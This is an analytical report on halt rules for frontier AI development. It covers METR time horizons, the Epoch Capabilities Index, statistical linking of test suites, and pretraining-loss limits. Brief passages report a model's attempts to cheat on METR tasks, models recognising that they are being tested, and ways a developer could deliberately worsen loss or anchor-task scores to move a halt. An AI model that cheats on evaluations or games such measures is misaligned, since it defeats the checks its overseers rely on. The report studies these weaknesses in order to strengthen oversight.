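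The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. The researcher found that 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. After adjusting for this noise, METR (2026) got a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, but warned against putting much weight on the exact number. A ten-hour halt line would therefore apply to Opus 4.6 on the headline figure but not on the private-task or adjusted figure.

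One experiment in the note raises a problem for halt rules, because it shows that a model could become more reliable and still move further from the threshold. The researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not quite done, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow. Without them, the curve can fall more steeply and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

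METR could choose a different curve for good statistical reasons. Of the curves the researcher tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same steepness for every model. Nguyen and Fithian improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Adopting either curve would change the published horizons by different amounts for different models.

Evaluators also have to decide which passes are genuine. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

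### Dating a 40-hour line

A revision also changes when people expect a model to reach a threshold, which matters to a developer planning its next training run. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on TH1, or about 4.6-fold growth in horizons a year, and 131 days on TH1.1, or about 6.9-fold.

If the trend continues, the wait for a given line is

days = doubling time × log₂(line / present horizon)

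A 40-hour threshold is 2,400 minutes. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes on the old suite, TH1, so models needed 3.05 more doublings to reach the threshold, or about 505 days. On the new suite, TH1.1, its horizon was 320 minutes, and models needed 2.91 doublings, or about 380 days. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, models would cross the threshold in April 2027 on TH1 and in December 2026 on TH1.1. The faster trend on TH1.1 accounts for about 105 of the 125 days between those dates, and the higher starting point accounts for the rest.

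The calculation is rough because it assumes that Opus 4.5 sits exactly on the trend. Using METR's intervals for the doubling time, the result ranges from 394 to 644 days on TH1 and from 311 to 468 days on TH1.1. These ranges overlap, but that is less reassuring than it seems. METR points out that the intervals reflect how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

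The choice of starting year matters about as much as the choice of suite. If the trend starts in 2024, the doubling times are 109 and 89 days, and the waits shrink to about 333 and 258 days.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with only about a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the TH1.1 trend had implied a wait of about five months for a horizon that long.

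Doubling times are less sensitive than horizons to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. A halt line depends on the horizons, so a 2.3-fold error would move the date of a halt by about 157 days on the TH1.1 trend.

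METR's usual method also leaves out human attempts that failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. On the same trend, that rise would bring the 40-hour date forward by about seven to ten weeks.

Kwa and colleagues had made a similar point in 2025. An unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts the estimates for all models together, so they were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Forecasts depend mostly on the slope, but a halt rule relies on the less certain estimate, because it depends on whether a particular model's horizon is over the threshold.

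### The harder suite of November 2026

TH1.1 could not have tested a 40-hour threshold, because METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports METR's results from a harder suite, TH2. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

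By then, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal, 2026). A work week is roughly 40 hours, so models were near the 40-hour threshold in November 2026. They would have crossed it at about that time on the TH1.1 trend, and some five months later on the TH1 trend. This doesn't show that the TH1.1 trend was right, because the suite changed in the meantime. "About a work week" is also too imprecise to determine whether a halt at 40 hours was due.

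Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. Human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. If a halt trigger used such a suite, a researcher who estimated a task at 30 hours rather than 20 would help decide when training stops.

METR's tasks may differ more from ordinary work than any two of its suites differ from each other. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also reports estimates by the investor Ramez Naam, based on data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put time horizons on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's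 chart were 33 and 41 times higher. If Naam is even roughly right, a halt line that drafters chose by picturing a day of office work would trigger long before models could do that work.

METR's open-ended tasks come closer to testing the abilities that worry people about automated AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff judged none of the designs useful, though Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A halt trigger could use a task like this, but its threshold would then be the staff's opinion of what is good enough. That opinion could shift as the staff saw better work from newer models, and a list of changed tasks or software versions would not record the change.

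## Keeping the threshold still while replacing the tests

Exam boards write new questions every year and still want a given grade to mean the same thing. They manage it with linking, a group of statistical methods that place results from different tests on one scale. When evaluators replace the test suite for a halt trigger, they could likewise convert the old threshold to the new suite instead of choosing a new one.

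### Shared questions and shared test-takers

Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60% on their exam and this year's pupils average 55% on a new one. The new exam may be harder or the new pupils may be weaker, and the exam board can't tell which from the averages. To find out, it needs something the two exams have in common.

One option is to reuse some of the old exam's questions, known as anchor items, in the new one. If both years' pupils do equally well on the anchor items, the two groups are about equally able, so lower overall scores in the second year must mean the new exam is harder. An old pass mark of 60% then corresponds to roughly 55% on the new exam.

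The board could also have the same people take both exams. This is awkward with pupils, who learn and get tired between sittings. The method suits AI tests better because a stored model doesn't change.

Item response theory can use both kinds of connection at once. It estimates ability and difficulty together, so two test-takers can get scores on the same scale even if they answered different questions.

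METR's curve is already close to an item response model. Rearranging its formula for the chance of success p gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here the logarithm of the time horizon, h, acts as the model's ability, and the logarithm of the human completion time, t, acts as the task's difficulty. METR takes difficulty from human working times, whereas an item response model estimates it from the AI results. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a very uneven guide to difficulty for AI, so a 180-minute line may represent different difficulties on different suites and may need conversion when the suite changes.

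### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models well only when their capabilities are near its difficulty.

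The formula can put benchmarks on one scale even if no single model has been run on all of them. Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard benchmark each have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the medium one. The formula places it 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 below the medium one, so the two benchmarks are 20 points apart. A newer model is run on only the medium and hard benchmarks and also scores 73% and 27%. It is 10 points above the medium benchmark and 10 below the hard one, so it is 20 points more capable than the old model, and the hard benchmark is 40 points above the easy one.

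In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the calculation needs many more overlapping results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now covers 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

The test results don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does halving them all and doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale those two models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, and o3 had 2.51, so o3's position on the new scale is

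130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 146.7

Every other score therefore depends on two models. Epoch AI treats their positions as exact, so if new results showed that GPT-5 was better than its earlier scores suggested, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and other models would tend to move down. Epoch AI says it may revisit these two calibration points, and that scores can shift slightly even for models with no new results. o3 scores 146.76 in one of its tables and 147.06 in another. The difference is tiny, since 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, but a halt line at 147 would apply to o3 in only one of the tables.

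A halt rule could prevent most of this drift by fixing the difficulties and slopes of existing benchmarks and estimating only those of new ones. Adding a benchmark would then not change the score of any model that hadn't taken it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar procedure for separate scores in fields such as mathematics. The procedure keeps most benchmark estimates from the general index and recalculates only the models' capabilities.

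Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. According to the summary page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public benchmarks to the internal ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A rule that set a limit of 160 "on a capability index" would need to specify which index.

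### Converting a 180-minute line

Suppose the drafters of the 180-minute halt line want to move it from METR's original suite, TH1, to TH1.1 without making the rule stricter or looser. The simplest conversion uses one model that has taken both:

new line = old line × (model's new horizon / model's old horizon)

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the anchor, this is 180 × 320/289, or about 199 minutes. METR published both figures for several other possible anchor models, which give quite different thresholds.

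| Anchor model | New horizon ÷ old horizon | Converted line, minutes | Does it stop GPT-5, at 214 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.07 | 193 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.11 | 199 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.17 | 211 | Yes |
| o3 | 1.29 | 232 | No |
| GPT-5 | 1.55 | 279 | No |

The threshold stops OpenAI's GPT-5 when anchored to any of the three Anthropic models, and lets it through when anchored to either of the two OpenAI models. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but a company arguing over the choice of anchor would notice it.

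Using GPT-5 as the anchor guarantees that GPT-5 stays below the line, because the conversion preserves its position relative to the line. One argument for this is that GPT-5 was below 180 minutes under the old rule, and a change of test shouldn't turn a permitted model into a forbidden one. But its old figure of 138 minutes was very uncertain. If that figure was too low by chance, the conversion builds the error into the new line, and every later model is allowed up to 279 minutes.

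Averaging over several anchors reduces the effect of chance, but a statistician could defend any of three ways to set the line, and they give different results. The geometric mean of the five ratios puts the line at 221 minutes, which lets GPT-5 through. Leaving GPT-5 out, so that it doesn't influence its own result, puts the line at 208 minutes, which stops it. Interpolating between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the nearest models on either side of the old line, gives about 247 minutes.

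The anchors have to be fairly close to the threshold. Anchoring on the two early GPT-4 models would lower the threshold to 76 or 117 minutes, but a ratio measured at five minutes is a poor guide to the ratio at 180.

Shared tasks would probably link the two suites better than the ratio of two horizons. METR left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. An item response model could use those 102 as anchor items and estimate the difficulty of the other 126 tasks in the new suite from each AI model's task-by-task results. GPT-5 might still land too close to the threshold for anyone to be confident which side it falls on.

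Converting the line through a capability index gives an even closer call. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect prediction), and fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. At 2.64 it would give 174, so a difference of 0.01 in the capability estimate decides whether the rule applies. For Claude Opus 4 it gives about 43 minutes, half of METR's lower figure for that model. Even when the correlation across many models is strong, the estimate for one of them can be badly wrong, and a halt rule always concerns one model at a time.

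### When the tests measure different abilities

Linking assumes that both tests measure the same ability. The ECI goes further and assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues accept is not really true. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but worse on GeoBench, which includes images and on which Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. If a reviser replaced image tasks with coding tasks, Claude models would move closer to the halt line and Gemini models further from it, even if the reviser did the statistics correctly.

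The same problem affects a switch from METR's suite to a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On METR's revised suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is about one and a half times as long as GPT-5's, and a 250-minute threshold would stop Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5. One of Epoch AI's tables gives GPT-5 an ECI score of 150.00 and Opus 4.5 a score of 149.93. On those scores, no ECI threshold could stop only Opus 4.5, because GPT-5 is very slightly ahead.

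A model with dangerous hacking skills but mediocre results elsewhere could also stay well below a threshold set on a general index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch AI publishes a Cyber ECI, which includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out, but drafters would have to set a separate threshold on it.

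No conversion can supply a threshold for an ability that the old suite never tested. Suppose a reviser adds laboratory biology to a suite of software tasks. The drafters chose the original halt line by considering what a model could do with software, so nobody has decided how much skill in biology would be dangerous. An item response model will still assign difficulties to the new tasks and produce a converted line, because models that are good at software tend to be good at biology too. A developer could break that correlation by training a model heavily on biology. The reviser needs a new judgement about danger, but the converted line can make it look as if the old judgement still applies.

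Work inside companies seems to differ from benchmarks in this way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates time horizons on real work that are far below those from METR's chart. He also found that the gap had widened, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. His estimates depend on a conversion from the ECI to METR's hours. That conversion may work well for benchmark tasks, but neither test contains the messy internal projects that Naam compared them with.

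### Missing models, bad timing and leaked anchors

Evaluators can link an old test suite to a new one by running the same models on both, but only while they can still run those models. METR's revised estimates cover only 14 of its 33 models, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR used its old software to test two models, one of them o1-preview, on the new tasks before developers withdrew those models. A halt rule could require developers to keep certain models available to evaluators until the next suite is ready.

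Even if every old model is still available, there may be none close to the threshold. Drafters usually set a halt threshold above what current models can do, so at first every model that could serve as an anchor is too weak. Shared tasks avoid this problem only if the old suite contains tasks that are hard enough.

The timing of a revision also affects when the halt comes. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. A model that solves such tasks would look more capable than it is, and the halt would come too early. An old, saturated test can make the halt come too late, because a perfect score doesn't show how far a model is above the test's level.

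Epoch AI's current method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so it treats one as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points. A model's other scores limit the effect, but few people would think of this cutoff as part of a halt rule. Evaluators can avoid these problems by linking the old and new suites while the same models still get middling scores on both, so the new suite has to be ready well before models approach 100% on the old one.

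Anchor tasks also have to stay secret, because a leak can distort the scores of models that never saw the answers. Suppose the anchor tasks have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model with a true capability of 150 should solve 73% of them. Because it saw some of the answers in training, it solves 88%, which suggests a capability of 160. It also solves half of the new tasks, so their difficulty is calculated as 160 instead of 150. Later models that take only the new tasks will then score about 10 points too high, and the halt will come early. If a developer instead trained its model to fail the anchor tasks, the new tasks would look too easy and the halt would come late for everyone. Results from other models would dilute either error, so it is better not to rely on one developer's models.

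Developers can influence an index by choosing which results to report. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may publish only their best scores, and counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Under a halt rule, a company near the threshold would have a reason to publish its worst scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another summary page, lists as a strength that the method can score a model from any subset of benchmarks. This flexibility is convenient for research, but a halt rule should specify which tests a developer has to run.

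### What the reviser still decides

Linking prevents revisers from picking a new threshold and calling it equivalent to the old one. It also prevents a less noticeable change, in which the threshold stays at 180 minutes but different tasks alter what that means. If the rule specifies the method and the evaluators publish their data, a rival company or a regulator can repeat the calculation and should get the same number.

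The reviser still chooses the new tasks and how to group them. The ECI uses average scores for whole benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues point out, even though the questions stay the same. The choice of models can also change the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up in AECI progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The method can change too, as when Epoch moved to a new statistical model to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

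Drafters can settle many of these choices before anyone knows whom they will favour. The 180-minute rule could have defined the anchors as all models that METR had tested on both suites and whose old horizons were within a factor of two of the line. Of the models in the table, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 qualify, and the geometric mean of their ratios gives a new line of about 234 minutes. GPT-5 would have been free to continue. Someone could still argue for a factor of three, but a drafter in 2025 couldn't have chosen the factor to help or hurt OpenAI.

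Drafters can't settle in advance whether the new tasks will still test the ability they were afraid of. A reviser who swaps software tasks for research tasks may be tracking the danger as it changes or may no longer be measuring it, and the linked scores could look equally good either way. Someone who understands the danger has to examine the tasks and decide.

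## Pretraining loss as a measure that does not saturate

Test suites need replacing because models eventually pass all the tasks in them. But a model can almost always get slightly better at predicting text, so the drafters of a halt trigger might hope to choose a measure of prediction once and never revise it. The obvious candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. It is measured after the first stage of training and before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and behave like an assistant.

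### How evaluators calculate loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Evaluators look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over the whole text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^L

N is the number of predicted tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. L is the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity.

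Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model, after "I", gives a 10% probability to "really", then 50% to "like" and 2% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss, and the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

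Better prediction also means better compression, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits. The three predicted words in the example need about ten bits. Pachocki regards training a better compressor as the main source of a model's intelligence, which other techniques mostly harness. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) offers some evidence for a link, having found a roughly linear relationship between language models' average benchmark scores and how well they compressed text. But Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* cautions that perplexity matches performance on practical tasks only in some settings.

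Loss has advantages over a test suite in a halt rule because nobody has to time human experts, write scoring scripts or decide whether a pass was genuine. Scaffolds also matter less, since evaluators run the model on plain text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

Loss does have a lower limit. Text contains things that nobody could predict, such as a random password or a programmer's choice of variable name, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss on some text were 0.69, a rule that halted training at 0.68 would never apply.

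### Tokens and bytes

The loss in the example is an average per token, so it depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the same three words the same overall probability, one in a thousand, but splits them into five tokens. The negative logarithms still total 6.91, and dividing by five gives a loss of 1.38 and a perplexity of about 4, although the second model is no better at predicting the sentence.

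Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters or bytes. The three words and the spaces before them have 22 characters, so both models have a loss of 0.31 nats per character, or 0.45 bits.

Without the correction, a common limit would treat developers unequally. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 780 on the same passage, but one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.78 and 0.60, so a limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first. Davidmanheim pointed out on the day the proposal appeared that Anthropic is in the second company's position relative to OpenAI.

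This correction is much more reliable than the conversions between test suites, because it needs only a count of tokens and bytes, not a choice of anchor models. Evaluators still have to remember to make it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o.

### Pachocki's common limits

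OpenAI's published losses are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that, according to overfeed.news' summary, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. At a loss of 0.69, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token is about one half, though there is no reason to think one half is special.

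The window is a forecast, and Pachocki did not name it as the first of his common limits. He leaves the level of that first limit, and the milestone for going past it, to an industry standard, with further limits to follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. A limit would give researchers time to find replacements.

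It is hard to say how long loss will take to fall from 0.76 to the window. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reaching the window would take five or six months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

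Part of the acceleration could come from the choice of text. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer models may do better on it because developers now emphasize code more in training. OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties with his proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) summarise in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: companies are hard to compare, loss is far removed from tests that anyone can act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and the lower bound on loss is unknown. Progress outside pretraining is the most damaging for a halt rule.

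### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from his reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

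The first three losses lie between 0.902 and 0.904. A halt rule based on loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3, although METR's revised suite gave GPT-4o a time horizon of about five minutes and o3 one of about two hours. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

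Reinforcement learning explains most of the difference, because it happens after evaluators measure loss. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques developers adopted around September 2024 let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A loss limit set slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023 would not have triggered a halt for most of the period in which reasoning models appeared.

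In Kaplan's view, a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most. Loss therefore suits a fire-on-high rule, under which a very low loss is evidence of danger and stops the work. It is less suited to a rule-out rule, because a model with a fairly high loss may still be dangerous. Pachocki's limits would serve as both kinds of rule, since a developer could continue as long as its model's loss stayed above the limit.

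In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how quickly models get better without any improvement in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected their losses for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would have continued even if nobody had improved pretraining.

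A halt rule with its limit frozen at one loss value would therefore let through models about seven points more capable each year, even though nobody had changed the rule's measure, text or number. If five points still corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, as they did when the index launched, the time horizon of a model exactly at the limit would double about every nine months.

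Ivanov isn't sure that his estimate applies to the leading closed models, and it could be off in either direction. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else, which would speed up the drift. But his 18-month period covers the early spread of reasoning methods, and gains that large may not happen again.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan also worries a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks this carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

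He would keep loss as one measure among several. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants developers to track a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would catch o3, but the first two need test suites, whose tasks will saturate like any others.

### Making the number worse on purpose

A developer near the limit has a reason to raise its model's loss, and Kaplan thinks it could do so while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable.

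Anyone would notice a trick like that, but a milder version works on the same principle. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its developer trains it to assign a probability of about one in 22,000 to each of 1% of the tokens in the test text. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 10, and the average rises to 0.78, which is enough to undo all the progress from 0.76 to Pachocki's window. A rule could cap the loss on any single token at, say, 5, but the average would still rise to 0.73.

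Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the pretraining code and data to look for such tricks, and perhaps give the model some extra training to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. The audit would then include elicitation, which using loss had seemed to make unnecessary. The auditors would also have to decide what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happens to worsen their loss on the test text.

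Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a developer sabotages it on a known text. This exception is important because developers subject to a halt rule have a motive to sabotage the measure, and they can do so if the text is published.

### The case for adopting it anyway

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI development.

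They take the omission of reinforcement learning seriously. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, but they see this as a reason to add more limits later. They worry less about the unknown lower bound and the gap between loss and practical tests, because both mainly affect when to apply a limit, and they believe a slowdown is already due. Someone who doesn't share that belief has more reason to worry about both.

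Their larger concern is what they call overhang, where companies under a limit on loss go on discovering better training methods without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or if it broke the limit, and in the meantime the unused methods could be stolen or leaked. Larsen and colleagues answer that a delay is still worth having unless the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer a version that also restricts research into pretraining methods.

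The proposal does not specify who would judge compliance, and its supporters back it only if a reasonable third party does so. They also expect that the standard will need repeated amendment as companies find ways around it. This defence is sensible, but it means that using a measure without a top score would not remove the need for revision.

### What a reviser could still change

A loss has meaning only in relation to the text it is measured on, so that text has to be chosen first. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, call the company's internal codebase "a very good held out" because they know it isn't public. Keeping the text secret protects it from contamination but makes it a poor common standard, because rivals would have to give OpenAI their models or OpenAI would have to share its code.

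Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared text, but that party would still have to choose how much of each kind of writing to include. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) argue that a single perplexity figure hides differences between kinds of writing, and they built a benchmark that measures 546 kinds separately. Suppose a model's loss is 0.60 on code and 0.90 on web pages. Its loss would be 0.75 on a text that is half code and half web pages, but 0.66 on one that is four-fifths code. If training must stop when loss falls below 0.70, the second text would trigger a halt and the first would not.

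Ivanov's results are more reassuring. He calculated losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the three agreed so closely that choosing among them hardly affected his estimate of the trend. Individual datasets agreed less well. As with METR's horizons, a trend across many models can be robust even if the figure for one model near a halt threshold is not.

A public text also has to be replaced once models have trained on it. Ivanov used only material newer than the training data of every model he tested, and each new generation of models would need newer material. Contamination lowers the loss and would trigger the halt earlier, so developers would want a new text, with good reason. The reviser could convert the limit by running stored models on the old and new texts, much as with test suites. This should work better for loss than for test scores, which bunch up near the maximum,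 but the new text might have a different lower bound.

Correcting for tokens looks like the easiest choice to settle, but Davidmanheim still worries about bargaining. Even if one side acts in good faith, the other companies don't have to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair, and a company that benefits from the uncorrected figure can stay quiet. Drafters can address this by stating the limit in bits per byte from the start. Neither company's published losses could be used unchanged because, as Kaplan notes, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

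Choosing the level of each limit is harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could associate 0.76 with mathematical breakthroughs only after they happened, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear in the next window. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to guess both the first and the second. Small differences would matter to the companies, because at the pace of 2026, moving a limit by 0.01 moves the date of a halt by about three weeks.

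The milestone that lifts the halt, "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", could mean a tool that catches most misbehaviour in a laboratory test or one that reliably catches a model trying to hide. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find out soon. To make the milestone objective, drafters would have to write tests for monitors, and someone would have to update the tasks and thresholds as models change. If the developers decide when a monitor is good enough, they can end the halt without changing the limit on loss.

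## When the developer revises its own trigger

A developer that writes its own safety policy usually picks the tests, runs them, interprets the results and can amend the policy afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. They include Magic, which promised to halt if it lacked the right tests, and Anthropic, which has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times as its models approached that threshold.

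### Magic's halt for missing tests

Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, before it had a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy used a score on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming-contest problems, as a trigger. Once one of Magic's models scored above 50%, the company would have to put the danger tests in place before going much further. If the tests weren't ready by then, it would halt development until they were.

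A score of 50% marked the point after which Magic would not continue without checking whether the model was dangerous. The score was not itself meant as evidence of danger, since a model can be good at contest problems and useless to someone building a weapon. This is a sensible rule to follow while a test is missing, because any delay falls on the developer, which is also the party best able to shorten it.

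The weakness is that Magic would also have judged whether its tests were adequate, so a thin set would have ended the halt as surely as a good one. The promise also dealt with tests that didn't exist yet, and it is less clear that it would have applied to existing tests that had saturated.

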